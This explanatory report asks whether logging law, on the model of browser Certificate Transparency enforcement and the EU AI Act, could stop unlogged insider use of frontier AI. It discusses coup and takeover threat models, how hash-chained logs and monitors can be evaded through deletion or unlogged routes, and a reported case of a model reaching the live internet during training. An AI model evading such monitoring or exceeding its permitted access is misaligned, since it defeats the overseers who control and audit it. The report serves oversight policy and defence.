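# Can record-keeping law stop unlogged use of frontier AI?

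## Unlogged use of frontier models and the idea of a refusing party

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models and sell access to the public, and their own staff use the same models or newer ones internally. A record-keeping mandate is a legal duty to create, keep or hand over records of specified events. Such mandates cover stock trading and drug manufacture, and the European Union has one for some AI systems.

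A legislature could order AI companies to log every use of a frontier model, but the order would achieve little if the model still worked for an insider who left no log entry. Web browsers set a precedent for stronger enforcement by refusing to load sites whose certificates carry no proof of public logging. No outside party appears to do the same for frontier models, and unlogged use would matter most when it is by the people who run or supervise the companies.

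### Who has privileged access

Privileged access is use of a model by insiders (executives, engineers, officials) with fewer limits or less monitoring than ordinary customers have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the phrase for access by both the people and the AI systems inside an AI company. Customers get a version of the model with restrictions on what it will do. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI research organisation Forethought, employees can often use a "helpful-only" version with few safety guardrails, and they have new models months before the public does.

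The difference between the two kinds of access may now be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who worry that AI is growing more powerful faster than humans can control it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relayed the story, the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones. Outsiders have no good way to check that.

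Insiders can also use staff-only tools for their own purposes. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. These are allegations, and looking up travel plans is far less serious than seizing power. Still, investigators could say what he had searched for, which suggests the search left some trace.

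### The exclusive access route

Forethought's report is about coups in which a small group, or one person, takes control of a state with the help of AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three things that would make such a coup easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them alone, developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable models. Logging is most relevant to exclusive access, because a few people with a much better model than anyone else could be enough for a coup even if no army or ministry had adopted AI.

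The argument for expecting exclusive access starts with rising training costs, which leave fewer companies at the frontier. Inside each company, fewer people get access to the most dangerous capabilities, for sensible safety reasons. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, citing productivity or legal liability, and a head of state could do the same, citing national security. Forethought thinks employees would struggle to stop either of them. If AI systems later take over AI research, most human researchers would no longer need access, which would remove the people who might have noticed something odd. The leaders could then hide how capable their models had become. In April 2025, Forethought noted that no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do.

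The uses Forethought imagines range from hacking a national army's autonomous weapons to activities that would look like ordinary politics, such as campaign messaging, alliance building and searching for legal loopholes in constitutional safeguards. In all these cases, Forethought assumes AI capabilities well beyond those of April 2025, and it acknowledges broad disagreement about whether and when they will arrive.

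Forethought recommends that AI companies log internal use and review it for signs of attempts to bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty. Reviewers should look for patterns across many sessions and know each user's role and duties, because a single request for help with lobbying or finding a software flaw may be innocent. For models without guardrails, a company could allow access only through an interface that logs and monitors use, or could require permission from several people. Forethought also wants people outside the company to know who uses its AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. For high-stakes uses such as military work and AI research, the recipients of this information would include government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors, and the public would get a redacted version. The auditors would need enough access to confirm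 that the information is accurate. Regulation could go further and require approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments.

A chief executive who wants unmonitored access can order someone to switch the monitoring off. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if the chance came to them, and that safeguards are harder to remove when other powerful parties have a stake in them. The first point is plausible, though it offers little protection against someone who has already decided to seize power. The second is a reason to look beyond company policy to law.

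OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by repeated trial and reward) and evaluations, as well as internal use of its coding tool Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September 2026, a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the system checks for models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, so it might not flag an executive who asks an obedient model for improper help. The people who answer its alerts also work for the same company as the executive.

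### What an access log can show

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* proposes that, as a minimum, companies log all internal use of frontier models and analyse the logs later. Each entry in such an access log would show who made the request, when, to which model, and what the request was. Compliance guidance for AI agents, summarised in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), also calls for recording the human who authorised the action, the data involved and its sensitivity, and the result of any policy check. The guidance favours writing each entry when the event happens over reconstructing it after the work is finished.

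A tamper-evident log is a record built so that a reader can detect later changes or deletions. It does nothing to prevent them. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice any change to the text produces a different one. Each entry in the chain carries the fingerprint of the entry before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then

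hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

and every fingerprint depends on all the entries up to that point.

Suppose a director at an AI company has used a model 100 times, and the log holds 100 entries. She then deletes entry 57. The stored fingerprint of entry 58 depends on h₅₇, the fingerprint of entry 57. An auditor who recomputes the chain has only h₅₆ to work from, so the result for entry 58 doesn't match the stored fingerprint, which reveals the deletion.

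If she controls the log, she can recompute the fingerprints of the 43 entries after the gap and present a clean chain of 99. She can also cut entries off the end instead. The simple hash chain in *PerceptFence* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that watch a shared screen, detects altered or reordered entries but accepts a log that has been cut short, or even an empty one. An outsider who already holds a copy of h₁₀₀, known as a checkpoint, can detect both tricks because the doctored log ends in a different fingerprint.

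Now suppose she leaves all 100 entries alone and uses the model a 101st time, through a route that writes no entry. The audit finds nothing wrong, because the chain is intact and still ends in h₁₀₀, which matches the outsider's copy. Serial numbers do not help, since the software assigns a number only when it writes an entry. The result is the same whether the unlogged use came after the last entry or between the 40th and the 41st.

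Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a short proof of this. Two possible histories, one with 100 uses and one with 101, can have identical logs. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so it cannot establish that the log is complete. Auditors of company accounts already distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event is in the record. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries a company has supplied but give no evidence about events it never entered.

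Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, studied the harness, the code that runs an AI agent and also records what the agent did. They added a hash chain to one harness's record, then made the harness omit a reply from the model in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

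A second record with a different writer did work. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness, at the points where the harness had to call the model and act on its surroundings, and compared the two accounts. In a test whose rules they had fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Zhao gives a similar, constructed example. A firm's signed log shows three emails from an AI agent, while the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The gateway record proves that a fourth email went out, but not who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

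Neither work deals with executives, and both apply to them imperfectly. The ledger could catch omissions because every call from the harness to the model had to pass it. A senior insider with a copy of the model and spare servers might be able to bypass it. A second writer therefore helps with unlogged use only if it watches every route to the model, and even then someone has to act when the records don't match.

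### Three legal responses to a missing record

Law can attach a consequence to a missing record at different moments. On a commuter railway, for example, passengers tap a card on a reader before they travel, and the railway records each tap.

One approach is an after-the-fact penalty, a fine or other sanction imposed once someone discovers the breach. On a railway, for example, inspectors board some of the trains and fine anyone whose card shows no tap. If the fare is £5, the fine is £80 and the chance of meeting an inspector is one in twenty, the expected fine is £4, so a passenger who cares only about money will not tap. The railway can raise the fine or hire more inspectors, but passengers can still travel without tapping, and the inspectors learn only about those they happen to meet.

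A market-entry check comes much earlier, like a transport authority's test of the card readers before a line opens. If the readers do not record taps properly, the line stays closed. That sanction is severe, but the authority applies it once and to the equipment. The test cannot show whether a particular passenger tapped on a given day three years later.

Refusal at the point of use blocks an act before it takes effect because the record is missing. The railway puts a barrier in front of the platform, and it stays shut until the card reader registers a tap. The barrier is an example of a refusing party, which is a person, firm, authority or program that declines to act unless it sees the required record or proof of it. With a digital log, the proof can be a log receipt, a signed statement from the log that someone has submitted an entry. Unlike an audit, refusal prevents the unrecorded journey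 from happening. It does so only if the barrier is the only way onto the platform, and station staff usually have a key to a side gate.

Penalties are poorly suited to the danger Forethought describes. They depend on someone finding the breach while an authority is still able and willing to punish it, and a person who has used a model to take over a government has little to fear from its regulators. Penalties may do more good earlier, by giving an engineer a reason to refuse when an executive asks for logging to be turned off. A market-entry check could confirm that a model's software is able to keep a log, but not that logging stays on afterward, and a company that never puts a model on the market may never face the check.

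Refusal would suit the danger better, but it is much harder to arrange. The railway's barrier works because the railway wants the fare and the passenger does not own the barrier. In an AI company, one chief executive may control the person making a request, the servers that answer it and the log that should record it. Engineers could write software that refuses any request without a log receipt. This would stop a careless or junior employee, but the chief executive could tell the engineers to remove it. Browser makers, by contrast, do not answer to the websites they turn away. No one has that independence from the leaders of an AI company, so refusal would depend on whether a law can create a refusing party.

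## How browsers made certificate logging binding

A website certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key, so that a browser can tell the real example.com from an impostor. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser trusts every authority on its approved list. One careless or dishonest authority could therefore give an impostor a certificate for example.com, and browsers would accept it. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs intended to expose such certificates. If every certificate appears in a public log, the owner of example.com can monitor the logs and spot any she didn't request.

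An authority with something to hide would simply not log the certificate. Browser makers dealt with this by making unlogged certificates useless.

### From precertificate to error page

Suppose example.com needs a certificate valid for 90 days. SSLMate, a company that monitors the logs, describes the steps in *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023). The authority first creates a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and submits it to several logs. Each log returns a log receipt, formally a "signed certificate timestamp". The authority then embeds the receipts in the final certificate and gives it to the site's owner. The precertificate is necessary because the authority needs the receipts before it can finish the certificate.

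When someone visits example.com, the site's server sends the certificate, and the browser checks the receipts before it shows the page. It verifies that each receipt was signed by a log on its list of recognised logs, then counts the receipts. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two different logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the receipts must come from logs with different operators. A server can also send receipts separately while it sets up the connection, and then two are enough whatever the certificate's lifetime.

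If the receipts don't meet Chrome's requirements, Chrome blocks the connection. According to *Certificate Transparency*, documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the visitor sees a full-page warning with the code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED, and the site's owner has to ask their certificate authority for a replacement.

An impostor who obtains a certificate for example.com and has it logged will still pass the browser's check. The real owner can then find the certificate in the logs and have it revoked, as *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) explains, but the impostor may already have used it. The check ensures only that the certificate is on record, so someone still has to read the logs to catch the fraud.

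### Chrome's condition and its newer duty

When an authority issues a certificate without enough receipts, Google does not treat this as "mis-issuance or a violation of Chrome's root program". The certificate fails to validate in Chrome, so the site of the authority's customer doesn't load. Google therefore does not need to discover the certificate, establish fault or choose a punishment.

Since 15 June 2026, authorities have also had a duty to log under the separate rules of the Chrome root program, which decides which authorities Chrome trusts. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority to log each precertificate to at least one recognised log before it issues the certificate, but only recommends logging the final certificate. *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, from the certificate vendor Certera, and *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs*,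 from DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, both overstate the rule by describing the logging of final certificates as mandatory too.

The authority's duty to log is separate from the browser's check. If an authority logs the precertificate for example.com once and embeds the one receipt, it has met its duty, but Chrome requires two receipts and still rejects the certificate. If the authority logs nothing, Chrome rejects the certificate and the authority has also broken the root program's rules.

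Google enforces the duty by penalizing violations after they happen. An authority that breaks a rule must publish an incident report, and Google may then limit Chrome's acceptance of its certificates or remove it from the trusted list. Let's Encrypt (2026), another authority, had to file such a report over a different requirement that took effect on the same day. Its policy documents had to state that it follows the root program's rules, and it had tracked the deadline but failed to add the statement. A browser could not have caught the omission, because certificates don't show it.

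The new duty also covers certificates that the browser's check had missed. Some organisations wanted to keep the names of internal servers out of public logs, so they asked their certificate authority not to log their certificates. Browsers would normally refuse unlogged certificates, but these organisations controlled their staff's browsers and set them to accept the certificates anyway. DigiCert ended the option not to log on 1 June 2026.

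### The phase-in and the other browsers

Google began with a penalty much milder than blocking pages. An earlier version of Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* lists the stages. From January 2015, Chrome withdrew the special status of Extended Validation certificates, which involve a stricter identity check, if they were unlogged, but it showed visitors no warning. From June 2016, it rejected new certificates from one authority, Symantec, if they were unlogged.

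In October 2016 Google announced that it wanted to extend the requirement to all publicly trusted authorities a year later. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, postponed the target by six months to April 2018. The delay gave other browser makers time to catch up, log operators time to build logs that could handle more traffic, and companies time to prepare controls for their internal certificates.

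O'Brien (2018) told certificate authorities in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* that the final rule covered only certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Visitors would first see the warning in Chrome 68, which O'Brien (2018), in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Chrome and CT Day in London*, expected around 24 July. By then, according to Chromium, nearly all certificate authorities had committed to supporting Certificate Transparency by default, so few sites were likely to be blocked.

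Spann and Basile (2018) told an industry meeting in *Apple Program Updates* that Apple planned the same requirement for certificates issued after 15 October 2018. Firefox did not follow until February 2025, when Keeler (2025) announced the check for version 135 in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*. Until then, an attacker with an unlogged certificate could still fool Firefox, though not Chrome.

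Firefox on Android followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026), though the check may not have worked properly at first. *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent*, a user's unconfirmed bug report to Mozilla from November 2025, describes that version loading a test site that sent no receipts. Microsoft's Edge also rejects certificates that come without the required receipts. Other browsers built on Chromium's code do not enforce the rule by default. Chromium's developers urge the makers of those browsers to contact them before turning it on, because a browser that cannot update quickly could cause trouble for certificate authorities and logs.

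### A receipt is a promise

The log signs a receipt when it accepts a submission, and it may publish the entry later. Apple recognises only logs that publish within 24 hours. Chrome checks the signature on the receipt but does not query the log to confirm that the entry has appeared, partly because the query would reveal to the log's operator which sites a person visits. Ristić (2022) points out in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that several log operators could collude to sign receipts for a certificate and never publish it. Google at first guarded against this by requiring every certificate to go to at least one log that Google ran. It dropped that rule for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, after introducing receipt auditing.

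*Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes how Google uses reports from Chrome to check certificate logs. Some Chrome users have agreed to share extra security data with Google. Their browsers send Google a random sample of the receipts they encounter, together with the certificates, and Google checks whether the logs contain those certificates. At a sampling rate of one in ten, the browser of a person who visits 100 sites would send receipts from about ten. Google keeps the rate low so that the reports don't overwhelm its servers.

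An attack on a large number of people would probably show up in the sample, but one aimed at a few people might not. The attacker could avoid users who had opted in, or block the reports while the victim was on a network the attacker controlled. Stark and Thompson expect that a determined or lucky attacker can probably always evade auditing, but with more difficulty.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, supports this modest view. It generously assumes that every browser takes part in auditing. Even then, auditing does not guarantee that every accepted certificate becomes public, although it can hold a dishonest log operator accountable for hiding one. Auditing also depends on the auditor, which for Chrome is Google. If the auditor receives a rogue certificate and ignores it, the audit never happens.

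Firefox does no auditing so far. Keeler explained that it verifies receipts as "counter-signatures", or extra signatures on the certificate, and left auditing for future work. In a reply, the developer Pierre Barre described log software that adds a certificate to the log before signing the receipt. That removes the delay, but the browser must still trust the operator to run the software honestly. Google is also testing a new certificate format that depends less on trusting a single party. According to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, a standalone certificate in this format needs signatures from both the authority and a recognised organisation that mirrors the authority's log.

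### Exemptions, lapses and the failures of March 2023

The logging requirement applies only to publicly trusted authorities. A company can run a private authority for its internal sites, install it on staff computers and log nothing. Administrators can also switch off the check for chosen domains on the Chrome browsers they manage, and Apple lets them relax it for internal servers. The rule also applied to public bodies that had no such setting in place. *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, a US government page, warned that staff would see the error on intranet sites whose new certificates relied on the federal government's own authority.

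A copy of Chrome also stops enforcing the rule after 70 days without an update. Google publishes a new list of recognised logs every day, and an outdated browser would otherwise reject valid certificates because its list lacks the newer logs that signed their receipts. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*, notes that Firefox uses the same period and that Apple's published policy does not mention one.

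The check can block sites that have done nothing wrong. On 15 March 2023 Sectigo moved its log Sabre to new software and mistakenly gave it the signing key of a test log. For about 20 hours, every receipt from Sabre carried a signature that browsers would reject. Authorities could have caught the error by verifying the receipts, and six evidently did. SSLMate identified twelve others that had embedded bad receipts without checking them. Those twelve had submitted 153,694 precertificates to Sabre in that time, including 83,024 from Microsoft and 42,363 from Amazon, and SSLMate presumed that browsers would reject all the resulting certificates.

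The owners of these sites had followed the rules, and their certificates may well have been in other public logs, but they still needed new ones. Sites hosted by Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content for others, kept working because Cloudflare tests each certificate and collects extra receipts if there are too few. A smaller failure in April 2021 had a different cause. Apple had just begun to require three receipts for longer-lived certificates, and GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) reports that connections failed because some GlobalSign certificates had only two.

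### Five conditions for a refusal that binds

The browser case suggests five conditions that a refusing party must meet for its refusal to be binding. The list is original to this report and based on a single case, so it is only a working test. In the list, "the user" means whoever wants to act without leaving a record. In the browser case, that is the website with the unlogged certificate, or the authority that issued it, not the person visiting the site.

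Refusal can enforce a logging rule only against those who need the refusing party. A public website wants visitors, and they choose their own browsers, so a site that Chrome refuses to load loses everyone who uses Chrome. Google could therefore start without Firefox, because a site that wanted Chrome's users had to obtain receipts whatever Mozilla did. The milder rule of 2015 had less force because a site with an unlogged certificate lost only a mark of status, and visitors could still reach it.

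The refusing party must also see the proof before the act takes effect. The receipts are inside the certificate, so the browser has them before it shows the page. If Google had relied on finding unlogged certificates later and punishing the authorities that issued them, it could have been too late, because an impostor may need a certificate for only an hour. The receipts are available this early because they are only promises to publish the certificate, so later audits have to check whether the log kept them.

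Refusal also has to be automatic and cause little disruption. In March 2023 nobody at Google had to decide whether to offend Microsoft or Amazon, because the software treated their certificates like any others. If each refusal had required a person's approval, the largest companies would have been the first to ask for an exception. Google limited the disruption by waiting until nearly all certificate authorities were ready, and the owner of a blocked site could fix the problem by getting a new certificate. Under the 70-day limit, Google lets an outdated browser skip the check because it considers blocking legitimate sites too disruptive.

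The fourth condition is independence from the user. Browser makers largely meet it, and no log operator can vouch for a certificate alone. Their independence is incomplete because Google also runs logs and a certificate authority, and Firefox takes its list of logs from Google. Apple keeps its own list. Independence fails most clearly on a company's internal network, where the employer controls both the site and the browsers and can turn the check off.

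Finally, it must be impossible to bypass the refusing party. Browsers only partly meet this condition, because some do not enforce the rule and Chrome stops enforcing it when its list is too old. An ordinary website gains little from these gaps, because it cannot choose its visitors' browsers or change their settings. An attacker targeting one person gains more, and has the most reason to look for a gap, because he needs only that person to be using a browser that does not check.

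## What AI law requires to be logged, and whose use it leaves out

Browsers could insist on log receipts because public certificate logs already existed. For frontier models, a law would first have to make someone keep a log. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These are systems in listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. A general assistant built on a frontier model is not high-risk merely because the model is powerful. Frontier models come under a separate part of the Act, which does not require logging each use.

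### Who must be able to log, and who keeps the logs

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. When a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

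The European Commission's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 has no general list of events, so the provider must work out which ones matter for the system's purpose. For a credit-scoring system, they might include the applicant's data, the score, the software version and any errors.

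Article 12 of the EU AI Act governs what the system must be able to record. It resembles a market-entry check, because the provider has to build the logger before selling the system, and the article does not itself order anyone to leave the logger running. Article 26 fills part of the gap by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions. If those instructions call for logging, a deployer who switches it off breaks the Act.

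Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, so if a system runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor alone may have to keep its logs. If an employer keeps logs for only six months and its software screens out a job applicant in January, the employer may have deleted the logs before she complains in September. Under a special rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires of them.

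Under Article 21, a competent authority can obtain logs from a provider by sending a reasoned request. The authority doesn't need to suspect a breach, so it can ask simply to check that a system complies. But the provider doesn't submit logs routinely, and the authority can obtain only those under the provider's control.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives an example that shows how much this right could help. A financial advice firm uses an AI assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts, and the model's developer has the model's internals and training data. The regulator sees only the harmful outputs and depends on the provider's cooperation for anything more. However, Article 21 would probably not help this regulator, because financial advice is not among the Act's listed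 uses.

### What the log shows about the user

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14(5) normally requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

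Suppose police run such a system at a railway station from 9:00 to 11:00, against a list of 300 wanted people, and it matches one passer-by. The log must record the start and end times, the list, the image that matched and the names of the two officers who confirmed the match. It does not have to name the officer who switched the system on or the one who chose the list. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active, so a single entry could cover the full two hours and thousands of scanned faces.

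For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't require the log to identify anyone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors aren't enough to comply where people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many failures to confusion about who delegated a task, who was supposed to oversee it and who made the final decision, and argues that the log should record those things too. An auditor would find such a log more useful, but the argument is less convincing as a reading of the law. The legislators required names in only one case, and they asked for traceability of the system's functioning.

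Article 12 doesn't require a tamper-evident log either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use or outputs, but this requirement doesn't cover an administrator who has legitimate access to the logs and deletes an entry.

Technical standards could add what the Act leaves out. Providers do not have to follow them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that complies with it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. CEN, the European standards body, put its logging draft out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard a year later. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international logging standard that reached its final draft in June.

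An earlier draft of the international standard included user IDs among the things to log "where privacy permits", according to a summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025). The draft also called for rules on who can read, write or delete logs. Logging user IDs may therefore become normal, but an organisation that writes its own deletion rules can let its leaders delete logs.

CEN's draft includes a clause on log protection, and its glossary defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". If the final standard required both, a hash chain would not be enough, since Zhao's proof shows that a log cannot establish its own completeness. The draft describes traceability more narrowly. Logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was functioning, and check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that standard without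 revealing who had used the system. The draft is stricter than the Act on retention, at least for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Their logs would have to last until someone could identify the harm and trace its cause.

### The postponed dates

No one yet has to comply with these logging duties. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The EU has moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *Article 12*, a page on the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act.

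The postponement came in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. According to its preamble, delays to the technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance had made the rules more burdensome than expected. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. If CEN publishes its standard on schedule, providers of systems for the listed uses will have about six months to apply it.

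Older systems may remain exempt for longer. Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already in service when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline for the systems they use.

### A bank, an API customer and an intelligence agency

The logging duties were written for users such as a bank that scores loan applications from individuals. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed use, except when the purpose is to detect fraud. The bank is the deployer if it buys the system, and it is a provider if it builds its own, even if it never sells a copy, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. From December 2027, the bank's system will have to be capable of logging, and the bank will have to keep the logs it controls. Those logs may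 show how the system scored an applicant without showing which employee ran the score. If the logs are missing, authorities can impose fines or order the system off the market, but Article 12 does not prevent the bank from using the score in the meantime.

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests directly to a company's model. Whether the customer has a logging duty under Article 12 depends on what it builds. An advertising agency that uses an API to draft slogans has no such duty, and neither does the company that supplies the model. A firm that uses the same API to build and sell a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so it must make sure that the tool can log its own operation.

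The model company will often have its own records for that tool, if only to bill the customer. An auditor could compare them with the tool's log to look for missing entries, much as the mail gateway revealed a fourth email in Zhao's example. The Act doesn't require such a comparison, and customers like the advertising agency aren't required to keep a log.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor that runs such a system for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. If police later use the agency's face recognition system to look for burglars, that use is no longer exclusively for national security, and the rules on biometric logs apply.

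This exclusion covers one of the routes to power that Forethought describes, in which a head of state demands unmonitored access to a model, citing national security. The exclusion applies only if that reason is genuine, but an outsider would struggle to show it was false without a record of how the head of state used the model. The exclusion also covers only AI systems, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must still meet the separate duties on the model itself, even if an intelligence agency is among its customers.

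### The rules for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to inform the companies that build on their models. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and other security threats. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them. Neither article mentions a log of individual uses.

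The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for a company to comply, though signing it is voluntary and a company can show compliance by other means. The Code's safety and security chapter defines insider threats to include hostile operations by senior management, and "use" of a model to include use by the company that made it.

Many of the security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. Signatories commit to keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. Copying the weights to a device the company doesn't manage should trigger an alert. Signatories also explicitly authorise the people and software with access to the weights, and review this access at least every six months. Other measures include background checks,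 periodic tests of staff integrity, and software that detects suspicious activity on all networks and devices. A company may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

None of these measures amounts to an access log. If a chief executive with authorised access asks an unreleased model 200 questions through the staff interface, the register does not change and no alert goes off, because no one has copied the weights. The detection software might record that her laptop connected to a server, but the Code does not require a record of the questions.

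One of the Code's measures commits signatories to limiting the number of people who can reach model weights through an interface without extra protection. *Safety Security Framework (2025)*, a template published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, summarises this measure as "limiting unmonitored internal access to model weights", which could suggest a duty to monitor all internal use. But a person can use a model extensively without having access to its weights.

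The Code comes closest to requiring an access log in its measure on monitoring models after release. The measure gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, including "privacy-preserving logging" of a model's inputs and outputs. Signatories must take the examples into account but don't have to adopt any particular one. The monitoring begins only when a model goes on the market, so it doesn't cover a model that the company keeps internal.

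The European Commission's code puts some indirect pressure on companies to keep logs through its rules on serious incidents. After an incident, a signatory must report the chain of events and, in its analysis of the causes, the inputs that led to the harmful outputs. It must keep the documentation for at least five years. Because such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident, the code calls for procedures to track it beforehand. A company without logs would find it difficult to comply. But signatories need only report what they know, so an executive's misuse leads to no report if it goes unnoticed.

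### An executive with an unreleased model

Forethought was mainly concerned about an executive with exclusive access to a model. Whether the Act applies to her depends partly on whether it regulates the model or the system built around it.

The staff chat tool is an AI system, and a company that supplies it to its own employees in the EU may have put it into service for its own use. That would bring the tool under the Act, as it did the credit scorer the bank built for itself. But the logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk usually depends on the purpose its provider intended, and a tool intended for research and office work isn't high-risk.

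One listed use overlaps with the activities that Forethought describes. The Act treats systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, except for tools that only help to organise a campaign. A tool built to write political messages aimed at voters would therefore have to be able to log its operation. It is much less clear whether the duties would cover an executive who quietly uses a general assistant for the same purpose. Her use might count as changing the assistant's intended purpose, which could trigger the duties, but the company would have had no reason to prepare for that when it set up the assistant. If she works in California and her plans don't involve Europe, the Act is unlikely to apply at all.

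The Act also has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that a company intends to sell, or uses for its general business, doesn't qualify. Article 2(8) is more useful to an AI company because it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The company could describe all staff use of an unreleased model as testing. Asking the model how to outmanoeuvre a parliament is not product testing, but without an access log it would be hard to establish that the executive had asked this.

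The law on the model itself is more disputed. Article 2(1) of the amended AI Act covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. On the narrow reading, a company that never offers a model to anyone outside the company has not placed it on the market, so the duties on models don't apply.

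The broader reading relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that the provider markets or puts into service. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exception would have little purpose if internal use were always outside the Act, so a company that uses an unreleased model to write the software it sells might be covered. But recitals help courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that its articles lack, so the company would have a serious argument that it is not covered.

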